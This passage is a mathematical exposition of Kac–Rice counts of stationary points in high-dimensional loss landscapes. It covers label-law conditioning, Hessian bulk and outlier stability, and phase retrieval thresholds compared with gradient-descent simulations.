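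This picture suggests how strong the signal must be for a local method to succeed. A random start has an overlap of about $d^{-1/2}$, which lies outside the band of minima only if λ is at least of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$. Power iteration, a simple local algorithm, provably succeeds at the same scale. Ben Arous and colleagues present the connection as a heuristic, since their counts are averages and prove nothing about the path of an algorithm. Ros and colleagues support the part about typical landscapes with a quenched calculation, which also gives a band of minima at the equator for any finite signal strength.

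The band is an obstacle for methods that descend this particular function. Algorithms that first rearrange the tensor into a matrix, or that use convex relaxations, succeed at a smaller λ, of order $d^{(k-2)/4}$. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, the two scales are 100 and 10, up to constants. A method with unlimited computing time would need only a constant λ.

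## Requiring a non-negative Hessian in landscapes made from data

In a Gaussian landscape, the Hessian at a stationary point is a standard random matrix plus one random number, t, that shifts all the curvatures equally. The Hessian of a training loss is instead a weighted sum of rank-one matrices, one per sample, with weights that depend on how θ fits each sample. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli extended the Kac–Rice count to such losses in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models* (2019). In their calculation, a probability distribution replaces t, and requiring a non-negative Hessian restricts that distribution.

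### Conditioning on the label law

The single-index risk on the unit sphere is the average of $\ell(z_i,z_i^*)$ over the n samples, where $z_i=\theta\cdot x_i$ is the predicted label before any link function and $z_i^*=\theta^*\cdot x_i$ is the true one. The label law ν is the distribution of the n pairs $(z_i,z_i^*)$. If θ does not depend on the data, ν is close to $\mu_q$, the normal distribution with unit variances and correlation q. At a stationary point, ν is usually different because the position of the point depends on the data.

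Now fix the pairs. Let $g_i$ be the part of $x_i$ orthogonal to both θ and θ*. It is independent of the pairs, so the $g_i$ are still independent standard Gaussian vectors, with d − 2 components each. Everything in the Kac–Rice formula then follows from ν:

- Orthogonal to the signal, the gradient is $\frac1n\sum_i\ell'_i\,g_i$. Each component is normal with variance $\mathbb E_\nu[\ell'^2]/n$, which gives its density at zero.
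- Towards the signal, the gradient does not involve the $g_i$. It vanishes only if $\mathbb E_\nu[(z^*-qz)\,\ell']=0$.
- The Hessian is $\frac1n\sum_i\ell''_i\,g_ig_i^\top-t\,I$ with $t=\mathbb E_\nu[z\ell']$, apart from a low-rank change. Its bulk density $\rho_\nu$ depends only on ν and α.
- By Sanov's theorem, n independent draws from $\mu_q$ have a distribution close to ν with probability of about $e^{-nH(\nu|\mu_q)}$. The relative entropy $H(\nu|\mu_q)=\int\log(d\nu/d\mu_q)\,d\nu$ is zero for $\nu=\mu_q$ and positive otherwise.

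The mean number of stationary points at overlap q is therefore a sum of exponentials, one for each label law, and the largest exponent determines the growth rate:

$$\Sigma(q)=\frac{1+\log\alpha}2+\frac12\log(1-q^2)+\sup_\nu\Big\{-\frac12\log\mathbb E_\nu[\ell'^2]+\int\log|\lambda|\,\rho_\nu(\lambda)\,d\lambda-\alpha H(\nu|\mu_q)\Big\}.$$

The supremum is over label laws that satisfy the condition on the gradient towards the signal. Adding the condition $\mathbb E_\nu[\ell]=e$ restricts the count to points with loss e. The formula does not apply at θ* when the labels have no noise, because ℓ′ is then zero on every sample and the first term in the braces is infinite.

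The maximising $\nu$ predicts the distribution of the pairs at the counted points, and $\rho_\nu$ predicts the Hessian spectrum there. Both predictions are annealed, so rare datasets can distort them. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli also give a formula for the quenched complexity, which has more unknowns, including the overlap between different stationary points of the same landscape.

With correlated inputs, latitude on the sphere no longer determines the reference law $\mu_q$. *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models: Discrimination between Structured Data* (Tsironis and Moustakas, 2025) replaces $\mu_q$ with a law that depends on the length of θ and its overlap with the signal, both weighted by the covariance of the inputs.

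### A check on least squares

Least-squares regression with n > d has exactly one stationary point, so the terms of the formula should sum to zero. Let the labels be $\theta^*\cdot x_i+w_i$ with standard normal noise $w_i$, let θ have any length, and let r = |θ − θ*|. The loss is $\frac12(z-w)^2$ with $z=(\theta-\theta^*)\cdot x$. The candidates at distance r from θ* form a sphere of radius r, so log r replaces $\frac12\log(1-q^2)$.

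At α = 4 the minimiser has r² = 1/3. A θ chosen at that distance without using the data would have a mean squared residual of 1.33. The minimiser has 0.75, because it partly fits the noise. For a given w, the prediction error z at the minimiser has mean w/4 and variance 3/16, whereas for the θ chosen without the data it has mean 0 and variance 1/3. The relative entropy of the minimiser's label law is 0.163 per sample, or 0.651 per dimension.

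| Term | Origin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + log α)/2 | Constants from the sphere's area and the Gaussian density | 1.193 |
| log r | Radius of the sphere of candidates | −0.549 |
| −½ log E[ℓ′²] | Density of the gradient at zero | 0.144 |
| ∫ log\|λ\| ρ | Determinant of the Hessian | −0.137 |
| −αH | Rarity of the label law | −0.651 |
| Sum | | 0.000 |

At any given θ, the probability of such a good fit to the noise is only about $e^{-0.651d}$. Such a fit still occurs somewhere in every dataset, because there are exponentially many distinct θ.

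Asgari and colleagues generalise this check by proving that rate trivialisation holds for strictly convex losses if a minimiser exists in the limit.

### Where the bulk begins

To impose positivity one has to know where the bulk starts. Write A for the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i\ell''_i\,g_ig_i^\top$, pick a number λ below its bulk, and let $R=(A-\lambda I)^{-1}$ and $s=\frac1n\mathrm{tr}\,R$. Taking the trace of (A − λI)R = I gives

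$$d=\frac1n\sum_i\ell''_i\;g_i^\top R\,g_i-\lambda\,ns.$$

The vector $g_i$ is not independent of R, because sample i contributes to A. If one removes that sample, $\frac1n g_i^\top Rg_i$ becomes an average over independent randomness and is close to s. Putting the sample back divides it by $1+s\ell''_i$. Substituting this and dividing by ns gives

$$\lambda=\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\frac{\ell''}{1+s\ell''}\Big]-\frac1{\alpha s}.$$

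The number αs is the Stieltjes transform of the spectrum, $\int\rho(x)/(x-\lambda)\,dx$. It is close to zero when λ is far below the bulk and grows as λ approaches the edge. To the left of the bulk, then, λ and s must increase together. The derivative of the right-hand side in s is non-negative exactly when

$$\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\Big(\frac{s\ell''}{1+s\ell''}\Big)^2\Big]\le\frac1\alpha.$$

This is the stability inequality. Its left-hand side increases with s, so λ rises to a single maximum and then falls. The inequality becomes an equality at this maximum, which is the lower edge of the bulk. Only values of s for which 1 + sℓ″ is positive on all of ν are allowed. Setting ℓ″ = 1 gives $s=1/(\sqrt\alpha-1)$ and an edge of $(1-1/\sqrt\alpha)^2$, which agrees with the Marchenko–Pastur law.

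The bulk of the full Hessian is non-negative if this edge is at least t. Equivalently, some s must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\frac{\ell''}{1+s\ell''}\Big]-\frac1{\alpha s}=t$$

together with the stability inequality. The equation alone is not enough, because it usually has another solution on the falling side of the maximum, where s is no longer the Stieltjes transform. Montanari and Saeed point out that the inequality is the counterpart of the "replicon" condition, a test of stability in spin glass theory. In earlier work on convex losses, it had appeared as a condition for an iterative algorithm, approximate message passing, to converge.

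Asgari and colleagues compared a bulk of this kind with simulations of logistic regression for three classes, where s becomes a 2 × 2 matrix. With d = 250 and α between 3 and 20, the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimiser closely followed the predicted density. They repeated the test on photographs of clothing that had passed through a random neural layer, so the inputs were not Gaussian. The agreement was still reasonable, but the measured eigenvalues were slightly smaller than predicted.

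### When one sample in ten curves downwards

Suppose ℓ″ is +1 for 90% of the samples and −1 for the other 10%, independently of the directions $g_i$, and t = 0. The mean Hessian is 0.8 times the identity, which is comfortably positive. The empirical bulk is non-negative only if some s between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$\frac{0.9\,s}{1+s}-\frac{0.1\,s}{1-s}\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha.$$

The left-hand side is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so α must be at least 5. The bulk starts at −0.10 for α = 4, at 0 for α = 5 and at 0.23 for α = 10. Even with a hundred samples per parameter, it starts at 0.61, well below the mean curvature of 0.8.

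For a general fraction p of negative curvatures below one half, the same calculation gives

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac{2}{1-2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The required ratio is 10 for p = 20%, about 24 for p = 30% and 99 for p = 40%. In the last case the mean curvature is still 0.2.

### Positivity as a restriction on the label law

In the example with 10% negative curvatures and α = 4, the bulk extends slightly below zero. To see how unlikely a non-negative bulk is, suppose each sample has a 10% chance of negative curvature. An unusual dataset could then have a non-negative bulk in two ways.

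One way for the Hessian to be non-negative is that the fraction of negative curvatures stays at 10% but the vectors $g_i$ are exceptional. As in the Gaussian case, this would mean moving a positive fraction of all d eigenvalues, and Maillard and colleagues put the probability at $e^{-cd^2}$ here too. The other way is that fewer samples have negative curvature. At α = 4, their share only has to fall to 6.7%. The relative entropy is 0.0068 per sample, so the probability is about $e^{-0.027d}$. For d = 1,000 that is roughly 2 in a trillion, far larger than $e^{-cd^2}$, whose exponent is of order a million.

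The complexity includes only the part of the exponent proportional to d. At that scale, requiring a non-negative Hessian excludes from the supremum every label law for which the bulk of the Hessian spectrum extends below zero, and leaves the expression unchanged for the other laws. If the unconstrained maximum is at an excluded law, the complexity drops to the supremum over the permitted laws.

For some losses, the constraint excludes every typical law. The quartic phase retrieval loss has curvature $12z^2-4z^{*2}$, which has no lower bound. Under the normal law $\mu_q$ with q between 0 and 1, some pairs $(z, z^*)$ make 1 + sℓ″ negative however small s is, so the bulk has no lower edge at any fixed α. The large labels that produced the logarithm in d log d also cause this problem. Maillard and colleagues avoid it by dividing the squared error by $a+z^{*2}$ for a positive constant a.

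### Eigenvalues outside the bulk

A non-negative bulk still allows negative outliers. In the ±1 example, suppose every sample has curvature +1 except one, which has curvature −1. The bulk is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which starts above zero for every α > 1. But the sample with curvature −1 subtracts $\frac1n gg^\top$ from the covariance matrix A of the others. The resulting matrix has a negative eigenvalue if $\frac1n g^\top A^{-1}g$ exceeds 1. For large n and d this quantity is 1/(α − 1), so there is a negative eigenvalue whenever α is between 1 and 2.

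In a learning problem, the signal can produce such an outlier without any exceptional sample. The relevant tangent direction is $u=(\theta^*-q\theta)/\sqrt{1-q^2}$, and the component of an input along it,

$$c=u\cdot x=\frac{z^*-qz}{\sqrt{1-q^2}},$$

is a function of the pair (z, z*). The curvature towards the signal is therefore an average over the label law:

$$u^\top\,\mathrm{Hess}\,\hat R\;u=\mathbb E_\nu\big[\ell''c^2-z\ell'\big].$$

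If the samples with large |c| tend to have negative curvature, this average can be much lower than the curvature in other directions. This happens in phase retrieval, where the term $-4z^{*2}$ makes the curvature most negative for inputs with a large component along the signal.

In the earlier example with t = 0 and curvatures of ±1, now with c standard normal, the value −1 could go to the 10% of samples with the largest |c| instead of a random 10%. The bulk would not change, because it depends only on how many samples have each curvature. But the average of ℓ″c² would fall from 0.8 to 0.12, because these samples account for 44% of the total of c².

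| Samples with curvature −1 | Bulk non-negative for | Curvature towards the signal | Whole Hessian non-negative for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | α ≥ 5 | 0.80 | α ≥ 5 |
| 10%, those with the largest \|c\| | α ≥ 5 | 0.12 | α ≥ 12, approximately |
| 15%, those with the largest \|c\| | α ≥ 7, approximately | −0.12 | No α |

The signal-direction test detects the instability when 15% of the samples are affected, but misses it when 10% are affected and α is between 5 and 12. In that range, the Hessian has one negative eigenvalue, even though the bulk is non-negative and the curvature towards the signal is positive.

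The reason is that the descent direction is only partly aligned with the signal. Split the Hessian into the curvature a along u, the block M for all directions orthogonal to u, and the vector b of mixed second derivatives between them. If M is positive definite, the whole matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when

$$a\ \ge\ b^\top M^{-1}b.$$

The signal-direction test checks only that a, the curvature towards the signal, is non-negative, so it can pass when the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. For example, if a = 0.1, the single orthogonal direction has curvature 1 and the mixed derivative is 0.5, then the smaller eigenvalue is −0.12 and its eigenvector lies 24° from the signal. In the data example, the leave-one-out argument shows that $a-b^\top M^{-1}b$ tends to $\mathbb E_\nu[\ell''c^2/(1+s\ell'')]$, where s solves the bulk equation for t = 0. At α = 10 this limit is −0.03. The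 example does not require the gradient to vanish. Adding that condition would make another low-rank change to the Hessian, which can move an outlier but not the bulk.

An exact count of minima would have to include the probability that no outlier is negative. Unlike the probability of moving the bulk, this probability can have an exponent of order d. For a given label law, b is a Gaussian vector with d − 2 components, and the probability that its length is smaller than usual by a constant factor is of order $e^{-cd}$, the same scale as every other term in the formula. The available bounds replace the probability that no outlier is negative by 1, so they can overestimate the number of minima by an exponential factor.

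### Four counts in order

Each additional requirement on the Hessian can only remove stationary points, so the complexities in the table decrease or stay equal from top to bottom.

| Points counted | Restriction on the label law | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| All stationary points, $\Sigma_{\rm tot}$ | Zero gradient towards the signal | Growth rate of the mean count |
| Index a vanishing fraction of d, $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ | Also a non-negative bulk | Growth rate of the mean count |
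| The same, with the signal not a descent direction, $\tilde\Sigma_0$ | Also $\mathbb E_\nu[\ell''c^2-z\ell']\ge0$ | Growth rate of the mean count |
| Local minima, $\Sigma_0$ | Not expressible through the bulk and the signal direction alone | Only the upper bound $\Sigma_0\le\tilde\Sigma_0$ |

Maillard and colleagues introduced the count with the signal-direction condition. Asgari and colleagues bound the number of minima using the count that requires only a non-negative bulk. This count also includes saddles with one descent direction, or with √d of them (100 when d = 10,000), because neither changes the bulk.

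The extra inequality is easy to impose because it adds only one more average over ν, yet it can determine whether the method rules out local minima. In phase retrieval, Maillard and colleagues find that $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ remains positive near the equator at every finite α, while $\tilde\Sigma_0$ becomes negative at some finite α. Because $\tilde\Sigma_0$ is an upper bound, a negative value rules out local minima in typical datasets even though the count does not account for the outliers.

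When $\tilde\Sigma_0$ is positive, one can still examine the points that dominate it. Maillard and colleagues use the maximising label law to compute where the outlier lies, then check whether the outlier is below zero. This check, which they call the BBP–Kac–Rice method, can show that the most numerous "minima" in the count are saddles with a descent direction partly aligned with the signal. It does not give a new upper bound, because the supremum remains positive and the check covers only the dominant points at a given overlap and loss. Points with a less common label law could still be true minima.

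### Reducing the supremum to a few numbers

A supremum over all two-dimensional probability distributions looks hard to compute. The logarithm of the determinant is the main difficulty, because it depends on ν in a complicated way. When the bulk is non-negative, it has a simpler form:

$$\int\log\lambda\;\rho_\nu(\lambda)\,d\lambda=\min_s\Big\{\alpha\,\mathbb E_\nu[\log(1+s\ell'')]-\alpha st-\log(\alpha s)-1\Big\},$$

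where s ranges over the values that satisfy the stability inequality. Setting the derivative in s to zero recovers the bulk equation, so the minimising s is again the Stieltjes transform divided by α. In the least-squares example s is 1/3, and the expression equals the −0.137 in the table.

Once s and $\mathbb E_\nu[\ell'^2]$ are fixed, everything except the relative entropy is an average over ν, including both conditions for a non-negative bulk. The maximiser is then the normal law $\mu_q$ with its density multiplied by

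$$(1+s\ell'')\,\exp\big(\text{a weighted sum of the constrained quantities}\big).$$

The weights are Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. The factor 1 + sℓ″ comes from the determinant. At s = 1/2, ignoring the exponential factor, it gives a sample with curvature +1 three times the weight of one with curvature −1.

The multipliers for the stability inequality and the signal direction are non-negative, and each is zero if its inequality holds strictly. One can therefore tell from the solution whether a constraint matters. $\tilde\Sigma_0$ equals $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ if the signal-direction multiplier is zero and is strictly smaller if the multiplier is positive.

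Maillard and colleagues solve the problem numerically. The inner problem, over six multipliers, is convex. The outer problem, over two variables, might have several local maxima, although they never found more than one when counting minima or points with a non-negative bulk. The calculation is less secure when counting all stationary points. Zero then usually lies inside the bulk, s is a complex number, and the solution is a saddle point of the expression instead of a maximum. They found two competing solutions in a small range of parameters.

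### What has been proved

The derivation so far treats large random objects as if they had already reached their limits. Turning it into a theorem is hard because the gradient of a training loss is not Gaussian. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli applied the Kac–Rice formula directly to this gradient, which requires showing that its density is bounded near zero. According to Asgari and colleagues, Maillard and colleagues fully treated losses without a signal and sketched the extension to labels from a teacher. They also had to assume that, with probability extremely close to one, the Hessian has no eigenvalues too close to zero. This assumption is plausible but difficult to prove.

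Asgari and colleagues avoid the non-Gaussian gradient by adding unknowns. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. Besides θ, they treat the vectors v and v* of predicted and true projections as free variables, and look for simultaneous zeros of

$$X^\top\ell'(v,v^*),\qquad X\theta-v,\qquad X\theta^*-v^*.$$

For fixed values of the unknowns, all three expressions are linear in X, so they are jointly Gaussian. They vanish together exactly when v and v* are the actual projections and θ is a stationary point. There is a complication, because the three are not independent. Whatever X is,

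$$\theta^\top X^\top\ell'-\ell'^\top(X\theta-v)=\ell'^\top v,$$

so a zero is possible only where $\ell'^\top v=0$. The same argument gives $\ell'^\top v^*=0$. The count therefore takes place on the curved surface that these two equations define, and a good part of the proof deals with integration over it.

Conditioning on a zero gradient changes the Hessian by a matrix of bounded rank, and a change of rank r can move at most r eigenvalues across zero. If the conditioned Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the original has at most r, so its bulk cannot extend below zero. The proof loses information about outliers at this step. For label laws whose bulk extends below zero, the proof bounds the determinant's contribution by a term of order $e^{-cn^{3/2}}$. This bound is weaker than the heuristic $e^{-cd^2}$, but still small enough to make these laws negligible on the exponential scale.

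Eigenvalues close to zero do not prevent an upper bound, because replacing those below a small positive number τ with τ increases the determinant, and τ can go to zero at the end. A matching lower bound would need control over these eigenvalues. Asgari and colleagues expect their upper bound to be exact when the conditioned Hessian has no negative outliers, but they do not prove it.

The theorem allows labels that depend on several projections, so it covers networks with a fixed number of hidden neurons. It requires Gaussian inputs and a loss whose first three derivatives are Lipschitz, and it excludes points where the slope of the loss is nearly zero on the data. When θ is unconstrained, the theorem can also include the signal-direction condition, with arbitrarily small slack, because ν can be restricted to a chosen open set of laws.

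The reduction to a few numbers also has a rigorous version, proved by Montanari and Saeed. For a single projection and θ of any length, they replace the log-determinant with an optimisation over s, and the bound over label laws with a bound over finitely many parameters.

These theorems do not cover the phase retrieval loss with denominator $a+z^{*2}$. Its curvature is bounded below but grows without limit as z increases, so its first derivative is not Lipschitz. Maillard and colleagues say their simplification has the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics, and they expect a full proof is within reach.

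## Phase retrieval: where bad minima vanish and where gradient descent succeeds

Maillard and colleagues applied their count to phase retrieval and compared the result with what gradient descent does. They keep θ on the unit sphere, use noiseless labels and Gaussian inputs, and measure each error relative to the size of the true label:

$$\ell(z,z^*)=\frac{(z^2-z^{*2})^2}{a+z^{*2}},\qquad a=0.01.$$

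The denominator limits the influence of large labels. The count rules out bad minima only at a sample ratio well above the one at which gradient descent starts to succeed.

### Minima that fit the labels but miss the signal

On the equator, where q = 0, the upper bound $\tilde\Sigma_0$ on the complexity of minima is positive for a band of loss values when α is small. The band narrows as α grows and closes at α ≈ 7.49. Above that value, the expected number of minima on the equator tends to zero, so typical datasets have none there. In the calculations, the complexity summed over all losses always decreased with q, so minima disappear from the equator last as α grows.

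The predicted projection z and the true projection z* are independent at a random θ on the equator, but not at the minima. The label law that dominates the count is far from Gaussian, and the predicted labels closely match the true ones on most samples, even though θ has no overlap with θ*.

The bulk of the Hessian spectrum at the most numerous minima starts at zero for every α that Maillard and colleagues examined, as it did at the typical minima of a Gaussian landscape. Minima with strictly positive curvature may exist in smaller numbers, but this calculation does not cover them.

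Minima with an unusually low loss lie away from the equator. For a = 1 and α = 3, Maillard and colleagues fixed the loss at half its typical value on the equator and found that the predicted minima all lie in a band at positive overlap with the signal (or, by symmetry, at negative overlap). A count over all losses doesn't show them because the minima on the equator far outnumber them.

### Why bulk positivity is not enough

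Without the condition on the signal direction, the calculation gives no threshold at q = 0, because $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ and the complexity of all stationary points stay positive at every finite α. Away from q = 0, both can become negative. At q = 0.4, for example, stationary points of every kind disappear at α ≈ 4.55.

Symmetry explains the difference. With unlimited data the loss depends only on q, so it is constant along the equator, and any variation there in a finite sample is noise. More data make the noise smaller, but multiplying a function by a constant does not change its stationary points, and the population loss has no slope or curvature along the equator that could outweigh the noise and remove them.

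For large α this noise is nearly Gaussian, so the loss restricted to the equator behaves like a spin glass without a field. Expanding the loss in Hermite polynomials gives a covariance ξ(u) close to a multiple of 3u² + u⁴, where u is the inner product of two points on the equator. The ratio ξ″/ξ′ is then about 1.8, and the spin-glass formula gives a growth rate of about 0.008 for minima within the equator, however large α is.

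These points are minima only relative to other points on the equator. With unlimited data, the loss curves downwards towards the signal everywhere on the equator, so at large α these points are saddles with one descent direction. $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ still counts them. The descent direction disappears only if the sample reverses the population curvature towards the signal, and the probability of that falls exponentially with n, so $\tilde\Sigma_0$ must become negative at some finite α.

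Up to α ≈ 7.0 the extra condition has no effect, because the most numerous points with a non-negative bulk already satisfy it. Above 7.0 the condition excludes these points, and the complexity drops to zero by 7.49. Cai, Huang, Li and Wang found that normalised losses of this type are benign once n is at least a constant times d. A count based on $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ could not have reproduced this result.

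### Testing the predicted minima

The bound of 7.49 is still too high, because $\tilde\Sigma_0$ includes points that have a negative eigenvalue outside the bulk. The label law ν that dominates the count can reveal such an eigenvalue. Write $t=\mathbb E_\nu[z\ell']$ for the shift due to the sphere, c for the component of an input along the tangent direction towards the signal, and s for the solution of the bulk equation. If the bulk is non-negative, the signal produces a negative eigenvalue when

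$$\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\frac{\ell''c^2}{1+s\ell''}\Big]<t.$$

The condition in the count is $\mathbb E_\nu[\ell''c^2]\ge t$, and both inequalities can hold at once. The two averages differ by

$$s\,\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\frac{\ell''^2c^2}{1+s\ell''}\Big],$$

which is never negative, because 1 + sℓ″ is positive on every sample. The average with the denominator is lower because it allows the other coordinates to readjust to the data during a step towards the signal. As in the example with curvatures of ±1, the descent direction is then only partly aligned with the signal.

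At the predicted minima the bulk starts at zero, so any eigenvalue that drops below it is negative. The BBP transition and the loss of stability therefore occur at the same α. At α = 6.5 the bound on the complexity is still about 0.007, but the most numerous points counted already have a negative eigenvalue.

Maillard and colleagues applied the test across the band on the equator:

| α, for a = 0.01 and q = 0 | What happens there |
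|---|---|
| 2.76 | The highest-loss predicted minima become unstable towards the signal |
| 4.39 | The lowest-loss predicted minima become unstable too |
| 7.0 | The condition on the signal direction starts to lower the count |
| 7.49 | The upper bound on the complexity of minima becomes negative |

The most numerous minima become unstable between 2.76 and 4.39. Above 4.39, the dominant points at every loss in the band are saddles, and Maillard and colleagues conclude that the true trivialisation occurs below 7.49. The saddles are strong evidence for this conclusion but don't prove it, because points with a rarer label law could still be minima.

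The counts are also annealed, so a positive complexity may come from rare datasets. When the complexity is this small, exponentially many points can still be few in practice. At d = 512, a rate of 0.007 gives a leading-order estimate of only about 36 points.

The outlier calculation also simplifies by treating the parts of the inputs orthogonal to θ and θ* as independent Gaussian vectors, although the zero gradient at a stationary point makes them dependent. On the equator, ignoring this dependence does not affect the signal's outlier, because replacing θ* with −θ* leaves the problem unchanged and so the correction cancels. At positive overlap the correction may not cancel, so the thresholds there are less certain.

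The map of the landscape also relies on the heuristic steps in the reduction to a few numbers. Searches started from α = 3.0 and α = 3.5 found the two competing solutions for the count of all stationary points, and the first solution jumped to the other near α = 3.4. The counts of minima are more reliable than the total counts because no second solution appeared for them.

### Where gradient descent gets stuck

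Even an exact list of minima would not show which of them gradient descent reaches. In spin glasses, physicists had found that descent from a random start tends to end in threshold states, which have a fairly high loss and a Hessian whose bulk spectrum just touches zero. Stefano Sarao Mannelli and co-authors argue in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) that gradient descent in phase retrieval approaches such states whenever it fails.

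On this account, gradient descent has two phases. The loss first falls until the run reaches a threshold state near the equator. If α is too small, the run stays there. When α exceeds a BBP threshold, the signal pulls one eigenvalue of the Hessian out of the bulk and below zero, so the state becomes a saddle and the run continues to ±θ*.

Sarao Mannelli and co-authors had already found the same mechanism in the spiked matrix-tensor model, where the task is to recover a hidden vector from a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor that both contain it. There, gradient flow can avoid exponentially many bad minima with probability one. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, explain this by the size of the basins of attraction. A random start almost surely lies in the largest basins, so descent succeeds once the states at the bottom of those basins become unstable, even if other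 bad minima remain.

### A descent direction that disappears

Simulations of phase retrieval nevertheless succeeded at much smaller α than this theory predicted. Bonnaire and colleagues traced the gap to the start of the descent. (Their paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization*.) They used the same normalised loss, mostly with a = 1, and computed when the Hessian has an eigenvalue outside the bulk whose eigenvector overlaps with the signal. In the limit of infinite dimension there are three regimes:

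- For α below 1.13, the Hessian at a random start contains no information about the signal. Descent ends in a threshold state.
- For α between 1.13 and 6.55, the Hessian at the start has a descent direction partly aligned with the signal. During the descent the corresponding eigenvalue returns to the bulk and the direction is lost, so the run still ends in a threshold state.
- For α above 6.55, the threshold states themselves have a descent direction, and the run reaches the signal.

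The curvature is thus more helpful at the start than later. At α ≈ 5.05, for example, the informative direction disappears after 3 units of gradient-flow time.

In infinite dimension, the descent direction does not last long enough to matter. A random start has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, which grows like $e^{kt}/\sqrt d$ for some constant k while the direction lasts. The overlap takes a time of order log d to reach a fixed size, and for large enough d the direction vanishes first. But log d grows slowly. The overlap has to grow by a factor of about 23 at d = 512 and 1,000 at d = 1,000,000, so making the dimension 2,000 times larger only about doubles the time required. At any dimension we can simulate, a run may therefore leave the equator before the direction vanishes.

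One of their runs, with d = 2,048 and α = 3.1, shows this. The overlap grew from its small initial value to about 0.4 in absolute value while the loss fell to a plateau. There, the state was away from the equator and still had a descent direction, and the run went on to reach −θ*. In repeated runs at dimensions from 256 to 8,192, the α needed for a given success rate increased roughly with log d, and no fixed threshold appeared.

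To see the infinite-dimensional behaviour at moderate d, Bonnaire and colleagues suppressed the early growth by projecting θ back onto the equator after each of the first 60,000 gradient descent steps. They then removed the constraint. The projection uses the signal, so this procedure is a probe of the landscape, not a practical algorithm. The success curves for d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 then crossed at α ≈ 5.5. A learning rate ten times smaller moved the crossing only to about 5.65, and extending the constrained phase beyond 30,000 steps made no visible difference. The remaining gap to 6.55 is unexplained, though Bonnaire and colleagues suspect further effects of finite dimension.

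They also tried the opposite approach of making full use of the initial descent direction. They computed the Hessian at a random point and started gradient descent from the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue. These runs recovered the signal above α ≈ 2.14. For α between 1.13 and 2.14, they stopped at points that only partially overlapped with it, so bad minima away from the equator can also trap descent when data are scarce.

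The constant a affects the start and the end of the descent in opposite ways. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 raises the threshold for an informative start from 1.13 to about 2.15, but lowers the value at which the threshold states become unstable from 6.55 to 4.65. The constrained runs for a = 0.1 succeeded from about 4.5 upwards, which agrees much better with the theory than the result for a = 1.

### Gradient descent against the count

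Maillard and colleagues used the same constrained first phase to test their count with a = 0.01. They ran between 1,000 and 2,400 simulations for each combination of α and initial overlap, each with a new dataset and starting point, using d = 512 and a learning rate of 0.0002. Each run had 60,000 constrained steps followed by up to 108,000 unconstrained steps. A run counted as a success if the absolute value of its final overlap exceeded 0.99.

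The failed runs ended at points that closely resemble the predicted minima. For final overlaps near 0, 0.1 and 0.2, their average loss lay inside the predicted band and close to the loss of the most numerous minima. At q = 0, for α = 3.5 and α = 4.5, Maillard and colleagues compared the distributions of the Hessian eigenvalues, the per-sample curvatures ℓ″, and the pairs of predicted and true projections with the calculation. All three agreed with it, including in the tails, except for a narrow feature at zero in the distribution of ℓ″.

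This agreement is informative because the calculation does not model gradient descent. It weights all predicted minima equally, whereas gradient descent could have converged mostly to an unusual subset. The label law is the most demanding of these checks, since every other quantity follows from it and a generic θ would give a Gaussian law instead. For comparison, Maillard and colleagues also made a replica calculation at the first level of replica symmetry breaking, which was less accurate for both the label law and the Hessian spectrum.

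The success rate crossed 50% near the α at which the most numerous minima become unstable towards the signal. Bonnaire and colleagues analysed the same loss across several dimensions and put the transition at about α = 4.0. Gradient descent therefore starts to succeed well below α = 7.49, where the upper bound on the complexity becomes negative.

For a = 1 the agreement is looser:

| Estimate for a = 1, starting on the equator | α |
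|---|---|
| Instability of threshold states, replica calculation (Bonnaire and colleagues) | 6.9 |
| Instability of threshold states, from simulated states (Bonnaire and colleagues) | 6.55 |
| Instability of the most numerous minima in the count (Maillard and colleagues) | 5.94 |
| Success of constrained runs, several dimensions (Bonnaire and colleagues) | about 5.5 |
| Success of constrained runs at d = 512 (Maillard and colleagues) | 4.15 to 5.20 |

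The count comes closer to the simulations than the two estimates based on threshold states do. But for this loss, the success rate at d = 512 rises so gradually that the choice of 50% as the criterion matters, and an error of a few tenths in α is clearly possible.

### Starting nearer to the signal

The theory is less accurate when the run starts with some overlap. Maillard and colleagues fixed the overlap at a positive value $q_0$ during the constrained phase and then released θ. As $q_0$ increased, the α needed for success fell quickly, and by more than the predicted instability threshold did. Gradient descent therefore succeeded in a region where the theory still predicts stable minima.

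Part of the mismatch comes from using $q_0$ as the overlap in the comparison. After release, the failed runs moved closer to the signal before they stopped, so the minima that trapped them were at a higher overlap than $q_0$. Using the average final overlap of these runs instead reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

Maillard and colleagues suggest that the remaining discrepancy arises because finite-dimensional effects are harder to control at larger overlaps and because the count is annealed. They expect a quenched calculation to move the predicted threshold to smaller α, toward the simulations. A third possible cause is the neglected effect of the zero gradient on the outlier, which would also be absent at q = 0, where the agreement is best. Until someone separates these causes, the success of gradient descent at positive $q_0$ does not show that it avoids stable minima, because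 the minima there may not be stable.

### Wider students at the start of training

Extra neurons can make the initial descent direction appear with less data. In *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026) studied a student with p quadratic neurons and a teacher with p* of them, using the same kind of normalised loss. They computed the BBP transition of the Hessian at random initial weights. α is the number of samples per input dimension, so at the same α, a student with p neurons has p times as many parameters as a student with one.

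In most cases the transition moves to smaller α as p grows, though in a few cases, depending on a, a wider student needs slightly more data. For a very wide student the transition tends to α = p*/2. With a one-neuron teacher this limit is 0.5, below which no method can do better than a random guess. For a one-neuron student with the same teacher and a = 1, the transition is at α = 1.13.

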